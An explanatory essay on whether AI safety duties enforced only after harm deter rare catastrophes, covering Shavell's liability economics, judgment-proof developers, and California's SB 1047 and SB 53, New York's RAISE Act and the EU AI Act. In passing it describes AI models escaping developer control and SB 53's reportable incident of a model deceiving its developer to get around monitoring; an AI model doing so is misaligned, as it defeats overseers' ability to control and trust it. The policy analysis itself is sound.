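# Safety duties enforced only after harm, and whether they prevent rare AI catastrophes

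## What it means to enforce a safety duty only after harm

A safety duty is a legal obligation to take precautions against harming other people. Hotel owners must guard against fire, drivers must control their speed, and lawmakers have begun to place safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Harm-triggered enforcement means checking for and punishing breaches of a safety duty only after an incident. Enforcement before harm uses licences, inspections, audits or fines, which can address a breach even when no incident has occurred. Modern legal systems use both, often for the same activity.

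The choice matters for AI because some of the harms legislators fear, such as a vast cyberattack or the loss of human control over a powerful system, are unlikely in any one year but would be very large. In most years, then, a developer that neglects its precautions will harm nobody. Economists and lawyers have studied for decades whether the prospect of punishment after a disaster is enough to make companies in other dangerous industries careful.

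Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sorted the law's methods by their timing in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The state can step in before a dangerous act, as when it refuses a company permission to run a nuclear plant. It can punish the act itself, as when it fines a hotel for operating without sprinklers, whether or not there is ever a fire. Or it can wait until harm occurs, as it does under tort law, which lets accident victims sue for compensation.

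### When a duty applies, and when anyone checks it

A safety law's deadline for taking a precaution doesn't determine when anyone finds out whether the developer took it, though the two times are easy to confuse. A rule that developers must test a model before releasing it sounds preventive, because the testing has to happen before the model could hurt anyone. But the check on whether they tested it may come the day before release, three years later, or never.

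The rule "test the model for dangerous abilities before release" is a procedural duty, which means it requires a developer to follow a process (testing, documenting, keeping to a safety plan) rather than achieve a result. Suppose a developer skips the test and, unknown to anyone, its model can help an amateur write a destructive computer worm.

Under a licence, the developer must show its test results to a regulator and get permission before releasing a model. Some places regulate restaurants this way, and the owner cannot open until the kitchen has passed an inspection. If a test is missing, the regulator notices at once and the model is not released.

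Under random audits, a developer can release a model without asking permission. Inspectors then pick some developers each year and demand their records, and a developer without test results pays a fine even if its model has caused no harm. Many offenders go undetected each year, but a legislature can reduce that number by paying for more inspectors.

Now suppose that the regulator may impose the same fine for the same missing test, but only after an incident. The duty is the same, but the risk of getting caught now depends on the chance of an accident, because nobody asks for the records unless a worm appears.

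A damages suit also comes only after harm, but the victim brings it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case much like this one, in which a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and within months somebody uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. To win, a victim has to discover that an AI system was involved, trace the loss to the developer's conduct and, usually, persuade a court that the developer took too little care. The skipped test would help with the last step, because courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. The sum at stake depends on the size of the damage, not on how serious the lapse was.

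### Harm-triggered by law and in practice

By law, some duties can be enforced only after harm occurs. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had a provision of this type. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it as a fine of 10 percent of training compute costs for a first "post-harm violation".

In the United States the Constitution has a similar effect on many private suits, even where Congress would prefer otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit reporting agency that offered businesses an alert when a customer's name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names, so the product flagged thousands of law-abiding people. A federal statute required the company to follow "reasonable procedures" to ensure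 accuracy, the kind of procedural duty now appearing in AI law, and gave consumers a right to sue over wilful breaches. TransUnion had used the same faulty procedures for all 8,185 members of the class. The Court let 1,853 of them sue over those procedures because TransUnion had sent their reports to potential creditors. It held that the other 6,332 could not, because their misleading files had stayed inside the company.

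The majority gives the example of a factory in Maine that breaks a federal environmental law. A neighbour whose land is polluted may sue for damages in federal court, but a citizen of Hawaii may not, even if Congress has passed a statute that expressly allows it. Exposure to danger is not enough for damages either. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, Justice Kavanaugh gave the example of someone who drives home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver and comes to no harm.

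The ruling restricts only private plaintiffs, and the U.S. Supreme Court left decisions about pursuing lawbreakers to the executive branch. State courts follow their own rules on who may sue. A person who faces imminent harm can still ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop the dangerous conduct.

Officials may enforce other duties at any time, but in practice they don't look for violations until something goes wrong. On a road without patrols or cameras, for example, police could fine any speeding driver but check speeds only after a crash. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, is partly similar. Its attorney general can sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But legislators dropped the independent audits included in an earlier draft, and Transformer's *California's latest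 AI safety bill might stand a chance* predicted that without them, detection would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up.

A safety duty may be enforced only after harm because the statute forbids earlier action, or because officials lack the inspectors or information to act sooner. A developer deciding whether to skip a test may see little difference, since early checks look unlikely in both cases. Only new legislation can remove a statutory bar, but a bigger budget or one well-placed whistleblower can enable officials to use a power they already have. A developer cannot be sure in advance that this will not happen.

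### Care, penalties and liability

Economists describe the developer's choice in terms of care, which is the money or effort a firm or person spends to make an accident less likely or less severe. A driver who slows down in the rain, for example, is spending time on care.

Beyond some point, more care costs more than it saves. Efficient care is the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its chance). Suppose a café's icy steps cause an average of $20 in injuries per winter day. Salting them once costs $5 and cuts the expected harm to $6, for a total of $11. Salting them a second time costs another $5 and cuts the expected harm only to $4, for a total of $14. Salting once is therefore efficient, even though some customers will still slip.

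The expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $50 parking fine that a warden imposes one time in ten has an expected penalty of $5, so a driver who values the space at $8 will park there. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), Shavell notes that someone indifferent to risk gives equal weight to a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing $500. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the larger, rarer fine more, which is one argument for severe penalties that are rarely imposed.

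Two rules govern who pays after an accident. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they caused, however careful they were. A demolition company that uses explosives, for example, pays for the neighbours' broken windows even if it laid every charge correctly. Under negligence, people must pay only if they took less care than the law required, so a driver who hits a cyclist despite driving with reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls negligence the dominant rule, with strict liability reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities. Negligence is also harder for a court to apply, because the court has to work out how much care the injurer took and how much would have been right, rather than observe only the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably class frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous and apply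 strict liability, but they note that judges are slow to add activities to that category.

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause, and is therefore indifferent to the part it cannot pay. Shavell gives the example of a movie theatre, where a fire could kill many people and the damages would far exceed the owner's assets. A fire that kills fifty people may then be no worse for the owner financially than one that kills ten.

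### The case for waiting, and the trouble with rare catastrophes

The best case for waiting until harm occurs starts with the fact that a firm usually understands its own risks better than a regulator does. Officials who do not know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire cannot set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but they can make the owner pay when somebody gets hurt. Waiting also leaves careful firms alone and keeps the courts' work manageable, because most dangerous behaviour injures no one. Shavell guessed that judging all of it would mean at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law now produces. Nobody has to write a detailed rule before understanding the risk, either. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as an advantage in a field where technology changes faster than regulation, since a court can decide what adequate care would have been once it knows the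 facts of the case.

This argument is strong for accidents like car crashes and falling roof tiles. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) considers knowledge and administrative cost, along with two factors that count against waiting for harm, the chance that the injurer cannot pay and the chance that nobody sues. Rare catastrophes make both of these problems worse and also weaken the argument from knowledge.

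Crashes happen every day, so drivers, insurers and judges can learn what careful driving is, but nobody has a comparable record for disasters that have happened once or never. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that people neglect such risks because no example comes to mind, because their concern grows numb as the number of possible victims rises, and because deterrence is weak. He thinks the inability to learn from experience justifies precaution in advance more than uncertainty itself does. A firm may still know its own systems better than any official does, but its estimate of a disaster that has never occurred is partly guesswork, and competition can favour the firms that guess worst. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, the tendency of the most over-optimistic bidder to win an auction. Similarly, the companies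 that push ahead fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. A lack of precedent can also weaken a later lawsuit, since courts generally refuse damages for injuries they consider unforeseeable.

The harm may also exceed what any firm can pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a model costs $5 million. If auditors check one release in ten, the fine must exceed $50 million to make skipping the test more expensive, on average, than running it. If only an incident can trigger a check, and skipping the test carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an incident, the fine must exceed $5 billion. The rarer the harm, the larger the fine must be, until it exceeds what the firm owns. A fine that is certain to follow the omission itself can be far smaller. In Shavell's example, a fine of a little over $1,000 is enough to make a firm buy $1,000 worth of fire extinguishers. Judges also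 sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair, which can weaken the deterrent further.

In the most extreme case, an event would destroy the institutions that award damages and collect fines, so the expected penalty for causing it would be zero, whatever amount the statute set. Executives would still have a motive to avoid such an event because they would suffer too, but that motive would reflect only their own losses, which are a tiny share of the total.

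Harm-triggered enforcement can still offer some protection against catastrophic risk, because a smaller incident can open an investigation. A developer that skips its tests may first have a small accident, and investigators may then discover the missing tests. How much protection this gives depends on whether careless developers tend to have minor accidents before major ones, whether anyone notices the minor ones, and whether neglecting the same precaution causes both.

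## Which AI safety duties can be enforced before anything goes wrong

California, New York and the European Union have all placed safety duties on frontier developers, but none requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. Their laws differ in what officials must show before they act, which records they can demand and how heavily they can penalise a developer. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have given the state a good deal of information about each developer's precautions, but no power to fine the developer until harm had happened or was imminent. Its 2025 law, SB 53, allows fines whether or not harm has occurred, but gives officials few ways to discover a breach.

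### SB 1047 and the dispute over acting before harm

SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for testing the model and limiting its dangers. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

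Much of the argument was about what should happen to a developer that neglected these duties but harmed nobody. Under the version before the Assembly in June 2024, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation. More drastic orders, such as an order to delete the model, required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The certificate would have worked much like a licence issued by an auditor instead of a regulator, although the committee denied that the bill created a state licensing regime.

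Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, declined to support this version. In a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it asked legislators to replace most "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety plan, and the first product launch under that plan still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a new state agency that had never built such a model could easily order the wrong precautions, and that a company would have reason to look for effective ones if it expected to pay for a catastrophe.

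Anthropic proposed that each large developer publish its own safety plan. The state could act against a company that had no plan, didn't carry it out or lied about it, but could not dictate what the plan contained. If shortcomings in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

This is Shavell's argument from knowledge, applied to an industry in which the firms themselves are unsure what works. It is persuasive against detailed technical rules, but less so as a reason to expect care about catastrophes, because a company discounts a future penalty by its own estimate of the danger. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that sceptics "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. But if a sceptical company is wrong, most of the harm will fall on other people.

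Supporters of the June version thought the state should not wait for a disaster to learn from. The committee's analysis quotes the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms, because models spread quickly and policymaking is slow. That is a reason to pass a law early, which Anthropic also wanted, rather than a reason to fine companies before harm occurs. Current and former employees of AI companies made a point more relevant to enforcement in a letter at the start of the analysis, warning that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Anthropic agreed that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so the disagreement was over whether the prospect of liability would provide them. Some opponents wanted neither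 approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), urged a veto and called the bill's requirements premature.

In August the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted many of Anthropic's changes. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The most important amendment limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Others dropped the planned state agency and lowered the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

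The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have let the attorney general seek a fine when a violation injured even one person, damaged somebody's property or posed an imminent threat. But the violation itself had to cause the harm or constitute the threat. Suppose a developer never tests whether its model can help design a pathogen, and the model then wipes a customer's database by mistake. Investigators might discover the missing test, but because it didn't cause the data loss, the attorney general could seek a fine for it only by showing that it posed an imminent threat. This requirement would have weakened one of the main hopes for harm-triggered enforcement, that a minor accident will expose the neglect that could later cause a major one.

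The fine might also have been small compared with the harm. A first fine was capped at 10 percent of computing costs. For a model that only just met the $100 million threshold, that was $10 million, a fiftieth of the damage needed to count as a critical harm. The cap rose to 30 percent for later violations, and a court could also have awarded damages.

The amendments limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Its proposal would have let the state act before any harm against a company that failed to publish a plan or carry it out. Under the final bill, the attorney general could not have fined a developer merely for having no plan. Oddly, the bill would have allowed a fine before any harm against a reckless auditor but not against a developer that ignored its own protocol.

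Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, which Calvin described as a high bar, because California courts grant one only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted audit report and protocol. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

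An injunction can stop a dangerous release, but by itself it is a weak deterrent. A developer that skips a required test saves the cost of the test if it isn't caught, and if it is caught, it may only have to run the test then. Developers that expect only an injunction therefore have some reason to put off testing until someone notices.

In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. It now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It still worried that the injunction power and the audits might lead to overreach. It also wrote that prescriptive rules might make more sense once the industry had established best practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years. On that estimate, its argument for letting developers choose their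 own precautions could begin to weaken in the second half of 2026.

Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Still, he agreed with Wiener in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### SB 53: fines without routine checks

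After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its final report in June 2025. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it described the group's approach as "trust but verify". Developers would decide how to keep their models safe, because they know the models best, but would have to disclose enough for outsiders to judge the result. The working group cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a cautionary example.

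The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, places most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

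When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

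The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists four breaches for which a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The developer can be penalized even if nobody has been hurt. For example, if its framework promises a biological weapons test for every new model and it releases a model without that test, it has broken the law and the attorney general can sue immediately.

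This is close to what Anthropic proposed in 2024 that the state enforce before harm occurs. The other half of its proposal was to tie a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its plan. SB 1047 would have done this, but SB 53 does not, so victims must rely on ordinary tort law. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them if they fail to do so.

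Developers also write the standard by which the state judges them. A large developer's framework must cover a list of subjects, including testing, security and the use of outside evaluators, but SB 53 doesn't say how demanding its commitments must be. The developer may revise the framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk that, under transparency rules alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 lets the state penalise developers for breaking their commitments, but a developer can reduce the chance of a penalty by committing to less.

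Anyone can see online that a company has published no framework or has released a model without the required report, but a skipped test or a concealed incident is much harder to detect. The state does not routinely inspect developers, and nearly all the information it receives comes from them. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, but SB 53 omits SB 1047's provision letting the attorney general see such material on request. California's attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena records, but needs some reason to start looking.

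That reason may come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These protections don't cover an engineer outside the safety team, though older California law protects all employees who report a breach of the law to the authorities. Verification therefore depends largely on each company's safety staff.

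Legislators had considered a stronger version of the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), late amendments meant to satisfy opponents removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

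The narrower definition makes some incidents reportable only if they cause harm. If thieves steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Similar limits apply to a loss of control over a model. One kind of incident is reportable even if nobody is harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

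Under SB 53, the state may never receive some of the most useful warnings, because the duty to report a theft of model weights may begin only once people have been injured. A thief could hold stolen weights for months before using them in an attack, and officials might still be able to act during that time. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

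A single fine under SB 53's lower ceiling may be too small to make a developer take an expensive precaution, even if officials detect every breach. In the invented example from the previous section, testing a model cost $5 million, so a developer that skipped the test and paid a single $1 million fine would still save $4 million. Under the original $10 million ceiling, testing would have been cheaper as long as more than half of offenders were caught and paid the maximum. However, a court might count one omission as several violations, and bad publicity could cost a company far more than the fine.

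### New York and the European Union

Illinois and New York have since passed their own AI safety laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began with much larger fines than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment kept most of the transparency duties and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

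The most distinctive feature of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this office will administer the law and enforce some of its provisions against large developers, while the attorney general enforces others. The office can also write rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York will have officials assigned to frontier AI, whereas California's attorney general must handle it alongside many other responsibilities. The New York officials may become better at finding hidden breaches before an accident reveals them, depending on the rules they write and the staff they get.

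The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has much stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the EU threshold. They must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. Finally, they must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

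These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission can now demand documents. If those do not settle whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

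The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million even if it had caused no harm. The Commission can impose such a fine for refusing access to a model as well as for breaching a safety duty, so a developer can't avoid a fine by withholding the evidence.

The Commission does not have to inspect every model, and developers can release models without its approval. But the signatories of a voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to give it a safety report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release it. Officials can read these reports, notice a missing test and ask for the underlying records before any incident. Whether developers should expect this depends on how many qualified people the Commission assigns to the work.

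The table classifies each law by how a developer's hidden breach, such as a skipped test, is likely to lead to a fine.

| Law | What must happen before a fine | Power to inspect | Maximum fine for a developer | Harm-triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed in 2024) | A violation causes harm or poses an imminent threat | Annual private audits; attorney general can demand unredacted protocols and audit reports | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | By law for fines, but not for injunctions |
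| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Any of the four listed breaches | No routine inspections or required audits | $1 million per violation | Largely in practice, unless an insider speaks up |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | A breach of the duties on large developers | Depends partly on the new office's rules | $1 million, then $3 million | Not by law; practice depends on the new office |
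| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | A breach of a duty, or a refusal to cooperate | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Neither, if the Commission uses its powers |

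## The economic model of liability, and firms that cannot pay

A developer that skips a precaution saves money now but may have to pay later if harm results. Enforcement triggered by harm makes the developer careful only if the possible payment seems to outweigh the saving. Economists compare the two using a model that Steven Shavell developed in the 1980s to study accident liability. The model also applies to fines that officials can impose only after an accident, because a firm weighs them the same way it weighs damages.

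### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes x for the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm an accident would do. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Efficient care is then the x that minimises

x + p(x)h

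The firm's own costs are different. It pays only if victims sue, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. The two sums are the same only if victims are certain to sue and the firm can pay them in full. Otherwise the firm takes less than efficient care. Shavell had health and environmental damage in mind as cases where q is low, since victims may be unable to trace such harm to its source, or may each lose too little to bother suing.

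Once h exceeds y, further increases in harm don't change what the firm expects to pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion learns that its model could do $10 trillion of damage rather than $1 trillion. It could not pay for either, so liability gives it no reason to spend more on care. This undercuts the best argument for waiting until harm occurs, which was that firms know their own risks better than officials do. The developer may well know more, but it has no financial reason to act on what it knows about harm beyond the value of its assets.

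### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and spending on care and the chance of an accident are both annual. Let p(x) = 0.01e^(−x/50), where e is about 2.718, and let h = 1,000,000, or $1 trillion. A firm that spends nothing on care then has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, and every $50 million it spends cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent.

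The total cost to society is x + 10,000e^(−x/50). It is lowest when one more million spent on care prevents one million of expected harm. That happens when 200e^(−x/50) = 1, which gives x = 50 ln 200, or about 265. At that level of care the chance of an accident is 1 in 20,000.

If the firm is strictly liable, has assets of 50,000 ($50 billion), and victims always sue, it minimises x + 500e^(−x/50) by spending 50 ln 10, or about 115, on care. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 1,000, 20 times the efficient chance. Another $1 million of care would prevent $20 million of expected harm but save the firm only $1 million in expected damages, so the firm stops there. If victims sue only half the time, spending on care falls to about 80.

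Suppose instead that nobody can sue, and the only sanction is a $1 million fine after an accident, the same amount as SB 53's maximum for one violation. The first million spent on care would reduce the expected fine by about $200, so the firm would spend nothing. In this example, any penalty below $5 billion imposed only after an accident would have the same result. If officials were certain to discover missing precautions without waiting for an accident, a fine of just over $265 million would be enough to make the firm take efficient care.

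| Situation | Care ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient care | 265 | 1 in 20,000 | 315 |
| Strict liability, assets of $50 billion | 115 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,115 |
| The same, but victims sue half the time | 80 | 1 in 500 | 2,080 |
| Only a $1 million fine after an accident | 0 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

With this curve, the accident chance is h / (q · min{h, y}) times the efficient one, as long as the firm takes some care. Other curves would give other ratios, but Shavell proves that the shortfall in care occurs whenever care has diminishing returns.

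Limited assets also affect whether a firm enters a dangerous business. The firm with $50 billion spends $115 million a year on care and expects to pay $50 million in damages, so the risk costs it $165 million a year, while the cost to society is $1,115 million. A product that earned the firm $500 million a year would look profitable even though society would be better off without it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million. Because the utility could never pay more than it owns, it may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

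### Liability, regulation or both

The model includes three of Shavell's four grounds for choosing between liability and safety regulation, leaving out administrative cost. A firm that cannot pay has a low y, and a firm likely to escape suit has a low q. Knowledge matters because a regulator cannot observe each firm's h and has to set one standard for all firms. After weighing all four grounds, Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on the risks behind typical lawsuits, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

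A single standard suits the average firm, so it makes firms that pose less risk spend too much and lets those that pose more spend too little. Regulation is still better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if firms pose similar enough risks.

Often the best policy is to combine regulation with liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need if victims could not sue, which spares the safer firms some expense. The prospect of damages leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. But this works only if liability is strong enough to make some firms exceed the standard. When q or y is very low, liability adds nothing to regulation. In the worked example, liability leads a firm with $50 billion to spend $115 million. If a regulator requires $265 million, the firm spends exactly that, even if it knows its system is far more dangerous than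 average.

Shavell also considers what happens when firms lack information that the regulator has about the danger. If firms underestimate the harm they could do, they take even less care than they would because of limited assets alone. Overestimating the harm leads them to take more care, which offsets some of the effect of limited assets.

These results assume that a firm must meet the standard before it may operate, as under a licence. Neither the two states nor the European Union requires a licence for frontier AI. If officials check the standard only after an accident, the firm pays any penalty out of the same limited assets, and only if somebody traces the accident to it. The standard then has the same weaknesses as liability, and the model gives no reason to expect it to make up for them.

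### Why negligence holds up better

A negligence rule gives a firm with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the required level of care owes no damages. Under strict liability, a little more care only makes the firm slightly less likely to owe them.

Suppose courts require firms to spend the efficient $265 million. A firm that complies spends that amount and owes no damages. If a firm with assets of about $368 billion were negligent instead, its cheapest option would be to spend $215 million and expect to pay $50 million in damages. That also comes to $265 million, so any richer firm does better by complying. Under strict liability, a firm takes efficient care only if its assets reach the full $1 trillion.

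However, the switch to negligence does not affect the firm with $50 billion. Being negligent costs it $165 million a year, $100 million less than complying, so it spends $115 million under either rule. The calculation also assumes that courts know what efficient care is. Few courts could work that out for frontier AI while developers disagree about which precautions are effective.

Causation creates a further difficulty, because a negligent firm may escape payment if the accident would have happened even with proper care. A developer that skipped a test might argue that the test would have missed the dangerous ability anyway. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that if courts apply this defence accurately, negligence can lose its advantage over strict liability. In the worked example, the assets needed for efficient care go back up from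 $368 billion to $1 trillion. With some kinds of precaution, negligence even does worse than strict liability. SB 1047's final text would have created a similar problem for its fines, because the violation itself had to cause the harm, except in cases of imminent threat.

### Precautions that limit the damage

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely but has no effect on how bad it is. Some precautions instead reduce the harm without making the accident less likely, as lifeboats do in a shipwreck. Similarly, an emergency shutdown system may not stop a model from escaping its developer's control, but it could greatly reduce the damage afterwards.

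A firm under strict liability then takes either efficient care or none at all, as Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, show. If an accident is going to bankrupt the firm anyway, making it somewhat less severe saves the firm nothing. The firm takes efficient care only if its assets are at least

h(x\*) + x\*/p

where x\* is efficient spending, h(x\*) is the harm that would still occur, and p is the chance of an accident, which the firm cannot change.

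Suppose that the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that a shutdown system costing $20 million a year would cut the harm from $1 trillion to $40 billion. A firm with $50 billion in assets could pay for the smaller harm in full. With the system, it would expect to spend $60 million a year, $20 million on the system and $40 million on damages. Without it, the firm would expect to lose $50 million a year, because it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything it owns. The firm therefore saves $10 million a year by going without the system, although the system would save society $940 million a year. Under the simple version of negligence, with no causation defence, the firm would install the system, because it would then pay only the $20 million for the system instead of expecting to lose $50 million.

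Rarer accidents make this problem worse. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the system would still be well worth its cost to society. But a firm would need $240 billion in assets for the system to be worth installing under strict liability, and $200 billion under negligence.

Many firms can take both kinds of precaution. A shipowner can buy better navigation equipment to prevent wrecks and lifeboats to save people after one. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that an owner with moderate assets may buy no lifeboats and then spend too much on navigation, because the lack of lifeboats makes each wreck more expensive. An owner with fewer assets spends too little on both. If AI developers respond the same way, some could spend heavily on preventing an accident while neglecting their plans for containing one.

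A low chance of being sued has a milder effect on precautions that limit severity, reducing care gradually instead of cutting it to zero. Courts can correct for this by multiplying damages. If victims sue half the time, for example, doubling damages restores the incentive, but only if the firm can pay the larger sum.

### Paying for care out of the money at risk

In Shavell's 1986 model, care is effort, such as a driver's attention, and doesn't reduce the firm's assets. AI developers mostly have to buy care, by paying for staff, computing time and security. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that buying care is cheaper for a firm that would lose everything in an accident, because some of the money would otherwise have gone to the victims. In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain that a dollar of care costs such a firm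 only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident when the firm spends x on care. If accidents are common enough, this discount can lead the firm to take too much care.

For rare accidents the discount is tiny. When the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, a dollar of care costs the firm 99.9 cents. In the worked example, including the discount changes the firm's $115 million of spending by less than $100,000.

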